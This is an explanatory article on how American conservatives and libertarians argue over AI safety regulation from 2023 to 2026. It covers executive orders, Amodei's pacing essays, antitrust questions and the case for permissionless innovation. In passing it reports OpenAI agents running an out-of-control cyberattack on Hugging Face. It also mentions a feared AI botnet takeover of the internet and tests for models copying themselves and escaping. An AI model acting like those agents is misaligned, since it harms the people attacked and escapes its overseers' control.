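# Conservative critiques of AI safety regulation and the American right's split with the AI industry

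## The American right, the AI companies and the rules in dispute

AI safety regulation refers to rules intended to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for instance by making developers test their systems, report on them, submit to audits or pay for damage. In the United States, most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used in training or by the developer's revenue. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

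Since 2023, American conservatives and libertarians have objected that such rules punish harms nobody has shown to exist, shield large companies from smaller rivals, open the way to censorship, serve a small network of donors and help China. Other conservatives want tighter rules on the same companies. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI firms asked for more oversight, and President Donald Trump answered that the threat of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026).

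Congress has settled very little of this. As of 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed one enacted law. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. The dispute has therefore mostly involved executive orders, state laws and bills that have not passed.

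### Groups on the right

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favour few rules and want to build and deploy AI as quickly as possible, ahead of China. Its best-known members are David Sacks, who served as White House "AI czar" and still advises Trump, and Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes this camp as the smallest in number, but wealthy and present at the highest levels of government.

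Free-market conservatives want light regulation and, where rules are unavoidable, one set for the whole country. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina have argued for this approach. Libertarians usually vote with them but have a broader objection to most government control of technology, whichever party exercises it. The difference matters when the government itself uses AI. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that progressive House Democrats have been looking to libertarian Republicans as partners on surveillance policy.

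The populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants them restrained for the sake of workers, families and communities. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, speak for it most often. Religious and pro-family conservatives hold similar views. Michael Toscano, who directs the technology initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that family life is fragile and needs care, whereas the technology companies see AI itself as fragile. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee prioritizes children and creative workers.

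National-security hawks want to keep the American lead over China, above all by denying China advanced American chips. Hawley is also in this group and has introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. Yusuf Mahmood, AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute, says the aim is enough transparency to hold the companies to account without so much regulation that the country loses the race. The hawks disagree about chip sales with people they otherwise agree with. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, both friendly to AI at home, oppose it.

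The size of each group depends on whether one counts voters or politicians. Tim Estes, founder of a company that makes AI tools for children's safety, told Mitchell that populists, pro-family conservatives and hawks make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. He offered no survey, and his business gives him a stake in the answer. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a loose pro-business middle that mostly sides with the tech right, which could be true even if Estes is right about voters.

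Some people don't fit neatly into any camp. Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Todd Young of Indiana supported a pause on state AI laws because they wanted to give Congress time to write federal ones, or to pressure it to do so. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* calls them "would-be guardrail builders". Others change position. Bannon was still listing Musk among the accelerationists in January 2026, but by September Musk was among those asking for oversight.

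### Six kinds of rule

Under **licensing**, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. This is the most intrusive kind of rule, and the one Republican officials have most explicitly ruled out. Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of 2 June 2026 bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

**Testing before release** means checking a model for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, before outsiders get it. Testing can be compulsory or voluntary, and the tester may have no power to stop a release. Trump's June order set up voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before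 releasing it to other trusted partners.

Several state safety laws require **published safety plans and incident reports**. Each company writes its own plan for guarding against severe risks and must disclose what has gone wrong.

**Audits** add an outsider who checks whether the company did what it promised. Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed them in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists the draft's main parts as reporting duties, mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protection and possible civil penalties. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the auditors, not the models, so the word "licensing" in coverage of the draft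 is misleading. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* likewise says that private auditors would examine developers after training and that no federal agency would hold a veto.

**Liability** works through the courts after someone has been harmed. Families have sued the chatbot company Character.AI, saying its product contributed to their teenagers' suicides. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI shortly before the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* appeared in June 2026.

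**Anti-discrimination duties** require those who build or use AI to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions treat protected groups unequally or lead to unequal results for them. They cover hiring, housing, lending and health care, and can apply to simple software. Severe harm from frontier models is a separate subject, although politicians often address both in one document.

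An objection to one kind of rule may not apply to another. The belief that no official should be able to veto an invention is a reason to oppose licensing but not, by itself, lawsuits. The argument that rules should come only after harm applies much more to licensing and compulsory testing than to liability, which usually begins with an injury. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the Obernolte–Trahan draft because its audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. That concern applies far less to a safety plan that the company writes for publication. A complaint about progressive ideology in anti-discrimination duties has no obvious bearing on testing whether an AI system can help with biological weapons.

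Another question is whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law with or without putting a federal safety rule in its place. The Obernolte–Trahan draft paired its audits with a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A conservative could support the audits and oppose the preemption, or the reverse.

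### Biden's order and its revocation

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), shows how different kinds of rule can end up in one package. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful "dual-use" models report three things:

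- their training activities and how they protected them;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Section 4.2 did not set a passing score for the tests or require companies to wait for approval. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, therefore classes it as applying primarily to government.

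Section 2(d) committed Biden's administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" in AI policy and to rigorous regulation against discrimination. These commitments differed in kind from the reporting duties, and a reader could accept either and reject the other.

Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other presidential orders and memoranda. The revocation, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI. Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also told officials to review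 what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American AI dominance.

### Two meanings of the split

The split between the right and the AI industry may refer to company leaders asking for oversight and Republican leaders refusing it. This happened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for "pacing", the companies' word for deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. Trump replied that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Both sides were divided internally. Huang has described the risks as overblown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that everyone felt urgency about guardrails and that the key was to design them without losing ground to China (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*).

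They may also mean an older and nearly opposite quarrel, in which conservative populists want limits on AI and industry lobbyists oppose them. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea, with only Tillis voting to keep it, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a lobbyist for AI safety said he could recall no recent defeat like it for the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz has since backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI safeguards, and Blackburn says that large technology companies contact her "every single day" to push back on her AI bill. On 9 September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale debated Joe Allen, a populist critic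 of AI, in front of a hard-right crowd in Dallas, and the pro-AI side lost, according to Smith (2026) in *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

Trump opposes several company leaders in one of these disputes, but in the other he sides with much of the industry against part of his own base. OpenAI's position is also awkward. Altman has asked for a slower pace, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group to which OpenAI belongs, has lobbied against a "patchwork" of state laws, though one can consistently want both a slower pace and a single national rule. Bannon called for more oversight in the same week as Amodei, alongside the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, as Hale (2026) reported in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*. This shared demand does not make Bannon and Amodei allies, because Bannon regards the technology companies as a danger in themselves.

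Another conflict fits neither description, because in it a company was setting limits on the government. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### Chronology

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes it.
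- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes American AI dominance federal policy.
- **19 May 2025:** Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- **May 2025:** The House passes a budget bill that would bar states from regulating AI.
- **July 2025:** The Senate removes that provision, 99 to 1.
- **23 July 2025:** Trump presents his AI Action Plan and, as AfroTech reported, an order against "ideological agendas" in AI models that federal agencies use.
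- **11 December 2025:** Trump orders the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, which alarms Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).
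- **May 2026:** Trump cancels a stricter draft order on AI and cybersecurity, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) recounts.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary testing and no licensing.
- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI models carry out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.
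- **July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which its supporters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, present as a uniform national standard for transparency and safety.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower AI development.
- **14 September 2026:** Trump calls the danger a hoax.
- **3 November 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.

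## What AI companies asked of government and how Republicans answered, 2023 to 2026

### Licensing in 2023 and the retreat from it

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to require companies like his to get a licence. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would hold developers to safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He did not want the scheme to slow down startups or open-source developers working below the threshold. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied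 that he loved his current job.

The other Republicans on the panel disagreed with each other. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina liked the idea of an agency and compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, seemed to take the danger seriously, and had opened by wondering whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. But he objected to an agency because, he said, agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch. He preferred to let injured people sue. Four months later, however, he and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework that included a licensing body. Marsha Blackburn mostly asked how AI would affect Nashville's musicians.

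OpenAI then moved away from its proposal. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and argued that such rules belonged in Washington. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that companies partner voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. Two months later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Ted Cruz asked Altman what a European-style system of prior government approval would do to America's position, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

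A licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting the main thing he had requested two years earlier. Trump's election cannot fully explain the change, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before it. The technology cannot fully explain it either, because Altman's 2023 case for licensing rested on how capable the models might become, and by 2025 they were more capable. This gives Republicans who distrust company requests for regulation fair evidence for their view, at least about OpenAI.

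### Anthropic and the June 2026 essay

Anthropic's position also changed, but less. Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that the country needed a system for testing and auditing powerful models, but his company spent the next three years supporting much milder laws. Amodei gave his reasons in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a free-market conservative would recognize some of them. He cited the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. By his account, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

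He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules. Under a fixed list, he wrote, requirements that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A statute is also much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

Anthropic therefore settled on transparency laws that require published safety plans and incident reports. It backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, SB 315 in Illinois and a federal standard. In June 2025, when congressional Republicans were trying to ban state AI regulation for ten years, Amodei opposed them in the *New York Times*.

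By June 2026 he thought transparency was no longer enough. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed Washington that spring. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Anthropic's proposal had these parts:

- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
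- The government could block or deter the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks in those four areas, and only in those areas.
- The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

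The second item matters most for the quarrel with Republicans. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained no such veto, and Trump's June order had ruled out mandatory licensing. Amodei thanked the administration for that order as a step towards a greater government role, then asked for the power that the administration had expressly declined to claim in it.

He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in the use of the veto. Anthropic had practical reasons to care about this, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March. The same protection would matter to a conservative who fears what a hostile administration could do with a power to block models, but the essay describes it only in outline.

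Amodei wanted more regulation in some areas, but he thought the Food and Drug Administration was likely to hold back AI-designed medicines, which typically face seven or eight years of regulatory process. He urged the agency to consider accepting computer simulations in place of some slow experiments.

### What each company leader asked for in September

The June testing plan would have let companies build as fast as they liked, provided the result passed. On 12 September, Amodei instead called on X for the industry to slow down and said Anthropic was committing alone to the first part of a three-part plan, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

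*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Security experts doubted this was feasible, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Neither his first reason nor most of the plan depends on the botnet scenario.

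Pacing, as he used the word, included letting outsiders confirm that models were safe, and it did not mean a halt to training. Even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would, he thought, greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now had models worth studying. His three steps ask different people for different things:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the testing organization METR, access like that of an employee, so that it can check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once, without waiting for anyone. Amodei also called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies, which would take a binding rule.
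2. **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, he wrote, and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Altman supported him over the same weekend, but on narrower terms. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that he needed his own government's help with international coordination. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, grouped Altman with Amodei and Elon Musk as leaders calling for greater government oversight. That description suits Amodei much better than it suits Altman's post, which asked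 for diplomacy. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, recounted that Altman added on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, responded favourably to the essay. The plan has three very different steps, and his response does not show which ones he would accept as law. On 14 September, Microsoft published a code of conduct that was meant to keep humans in control of AI and contained no requests to government.

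Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with all of them. On 14 September Trump telephoned him while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put the president on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. A slower build-out would need fewer of Nvidia's chips, and technology stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of one. The industry's best-known dissenter was therefore not neutral, though his interest doesn't make him wrong, any more than Amodei's makes Amodei wrong.

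### The answers from Trump, Sacks, Johnson and Vance

Trump first answered in Ireland on Sunday 13 September. He attributed the new warnings to "a lot of negative forces" who he said were raising things that would not happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu (2026) noted in *Washington's AI paralysis* that it was unclear whom he meant by "negative forces", since the heads of America's own leading laboratories were the ones calling to slow down.

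The next day, in his "hoax" posts, he likened the people asking for guardrails to those who had warned about climate change, and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly applied.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with what Trump's own allies were saying. Basu reported that investors close to the administration saw the alarm as a ploy by the dominant companies to lock in favourable rules. The same rule is unlikely to both ruin the large laboratories and protect them from competition. Trump's question would embarrass the companies if they had asked for something ruinous, but Amodei had requested outside inspection, permission to coordinate, and diplomacy.

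Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president still left room for government control of AI companies. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News noted that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. He rejected general rules written in advance but kept control that depends on the president's judgment in each case, which libertarians have as much reason to worry about.

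David Sacks gave the most serious reply. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really believed the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Other conservatives attacked the antitrust request directly. In a line above *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), The Patriot Post told the companies to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

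House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's point that the laboratories could slow down without Congress, and he rejected an emergency moratorium. He appeared to take the danger seriously but doubted that Congress knew how to address it. On NBC's *Meet the Press* he said that he would recall the House and hold a vote "if we had the solution", and warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories to meet as soon as possible to agree on a common approach to safety.

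Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He kept to that position on 29 September, when he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

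### Republicans who wanted more than Trump did

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. This put him closer to Amodei than to the president on the speed of development. He was also running in a swing state, with the election seven weeks away and AI now a political liability. His statement did not commit him to any particular bill.

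John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, had more influence. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were pursuing a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The plan would impose a legal duty, which Altman had not requested, but would not by itself bring about the slowdown that Amodei had requested. Hawley was investigating the "existential risk" from AI, the possibility that it could end humanity or permanently ruin humanity's future.

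Basu's account of these positions appeared early on 14 September and does not mention the hoax posts, so the positions are better read as disagreements with Trump's policy than as replies to what he wrote that day. Rogers wanted a slower pace, Thune wanted tests and reports, and Hawley wanted answers, so they did not amount to a faction. But all three believed that severe risk from AI is a proper subject for government, which put Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Hawley, its best-known populist, at odds with the president. Basu judged that narrow bipartisan measures had a chance, but that any meaningful law would still have to survive Trump's veto.

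### Whether a company can slow down alone

Sacks's reply sounds like common sense. Someone who thinks the car is going too fast should take his foot off the accelerator. But the companies believe they are in a race, and in a race, what a company loses by slowing down depends on what the others do.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for the company concerned.

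| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Sacks's argument works only if a company's refusal to slow down first proves bad faith, and it doesn't, because a company in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

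The table leaves out the problem of competition. The danger Amodei describes comes from whichever company has the most capable and least controlled model. If Anthropic slows down and its rivals do not, one of them will have the dangerous model at about the same time. Anthropic will have fallen behind without making the public much safer.

But the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong description. Amodei and Altman say that the risks are catastrophic, and a catastrophe would hurt the winner of the race too. If so, mutual pacing should be worth more to them than winning. If its value to each company rises from 3 to 5, A now prefers to pace if B paces (5 against 4) and to race only if B races. A can't be sure that B will pace, but if *p* is the probability that it will, A expects 5*p* from pacing and 1 + 3*p* from racing, so it should pace whenever *p* is greater than one half.

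Under these conditions, Sacks could be right that compulsion is unnecessary, because credible promises would be enough. Embedded evaluators are meant to make the promises credible, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. But the more companies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will pace. If A has three rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of pacing, the chance that all three will do so is about 51%. With a fourth rival it drops to 41%, and one company that keeps racing may be enough to undo the arrangement. A law that binds every domestic company removes this uncertainty at home, but it doesn't bind laboratories in China.

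Sacks has better evidence in the companies' own conduct. A company that is ahead can give up some of its lead without falling behind, and Karpf, who criticizes the industry from a quite different direction, observed that Anthropic was winning. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In the newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic's step on its own in September was to admit evaluators, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development.

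OpenAI's behaviour was also mixed. At the end of September Altman said that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sacks could argue that OpenAI didn't need a law to listen to its own staff, while Amodei could cite the episode as evidence that voluntary restraint fails under commercial pressure.

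Amodei believes that going first has some effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he wrote, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it is the sort of market pressure that Sacks ought to like. It works best for the leading company, though, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. It also seems better suited to spreading cheap practices than expensive ones such as slowing down.

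### What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to train its next model more slowly has made no agreement, so Sacks is correct that no laboratory needs a waiver to slow down alone. The waiver matters for Amodei's second step, in which competitors would decide on limits together. In his essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations.

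Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without hearing any justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to improve products more slowly could fall under either approach. In an uncomfortable precedent for the AI laboratories, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The laboratories would say that the carmakers delayed a safety technology, whereas they themselves want to delay a hazard, but the form of the agreement is much the same.

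A good motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument, on the ground that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group could not decide otherwise. AI laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

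Antitrust law still allows competitors to cooperate in many ways. They may lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrain them all. They can generally share safety research and warnings about attacks, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They can also develop common testing methods through an open standards body, although courts watch for abuse. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a plastic rival, and the Supreme Court held that they could be liable. The legal danger for AI companies begins when they discuss release dates, caps on computing power or how fast each will let its models improve, which are the subjects a pacing agreement would have to spell out.

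Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for triple damages and an injunction. Stan reported that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a 15 September statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

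The plaintiffs have a real case if the companies used those weeks of work to settle how quickly to train the next generation. Comparing methods for monitoring their agents would be ordinary. The companies' public enthusiasm for the same idea is weaker evidence, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour does not by itself establish a conspiracy.

Sacks's answer therefore addresses only part of the problem. Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, but the incentives discourage it from doing so. A joint slowdown would change those incentives, but it risks violating antitrust law. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could impose the same limit on every company so that they wouldn't need an agreement. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent for limited protection under presidential supervision. It shields approved voluntary agreements from antitrust claims,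 and the first Trump administration used that provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

Suspicion of a broad exemption is still reasonable, and some liberals share it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Competitors who may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could easily discuss other things too, and an exemption that let them set the limits would be hard to police. This is a stronger argument for having government set the limits than for having no limits.

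### The White House accord and Amodei's November proposals

Johnson's summit took place in some form on 29 September, when Trump gathered the company leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now wanted the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only a start. Huang said safety was how the industry would earn trust.

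Two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump was sponsoring a safety agreement with the companies he had mocked. The accord adopts something like Amodei's embedded evaluators but leaves out the legal requirement. Before the accord, Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf had replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves open the possibility of a legal requirement. Basu summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

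Altman's request for help with international coordination also got a partial answer. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what either side builds. Amodei praised the hotline in his November essay.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was asking for more legislation than he had in June. His outline for a federal law calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development. He now wanted legislation to limit the rate of progress, which in September he had looked to companies to do by coordinating with each other, with government support. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build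 powerful AI first, a view Trump shares.

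## The libertarian case against regulating before harm is shown

Amodei wants a law in place before a catastrophe happens, but libertarians object to acting that early. They favour permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with harms once they have been shown. The opposite is the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach.

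Thierer accepts in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that many schemes lie between these two poles, but he thinks the crucial issue is where the law starts. The starting point determines who has to produce the evidence. Nobody fully understands frontier models, so a regulator would struggle to prove one dangerous, a developer would struggle to prove it safe, and whichever of them carries the burden of proof will often lose.

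Thierer allows for some precaution, and told R Street that the case for it is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Very few harms would qualify if all five conditions were required. For example, a pandemic started with an engineered virus would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it might not be highly probable in any given year.

### Four premises

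Libertarians argue that regulators cannot foresee harms, that rules made in advance block benefits nobody sees, that existing law can deal with the harms that do occur, and that governments keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

The claim about foresight owes most to Friedrich Hayek. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and no central planner can collect it. An official in Washington likewise can't know what nurses, programmers and machine shops will do with an AI model. This is a strong argument against detailed rules about how people may use AI, but a weaker one against testing frontier models, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about what those models can do, and a duty to report would spread it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted some rules made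 in advance, such as bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours.

Thierer predicts in *Permissionless Innovation* that precaution as a general policy would mean fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. These losses are hard to notice, since nobody can identify the patients who would have been cured by a drug that was never developed. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, quoted in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, adds that caution can itself be dangerous. If trying new things becomes harder, people will try fewer of them, and existing hazards will go on doing harm.

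Thierer's example is nuclear power, which he says precaution has essentially driven "out of existence". He exaggerates, because reactors still generate nearly a fifth of American electricity. But the country has finished very few new ones since the 1980s, and pollution from the coal plants that ran instead killed people. The argument applies to rules that delay or stop a product, and a duty to publish a safety plan does much less to delay or stop one.

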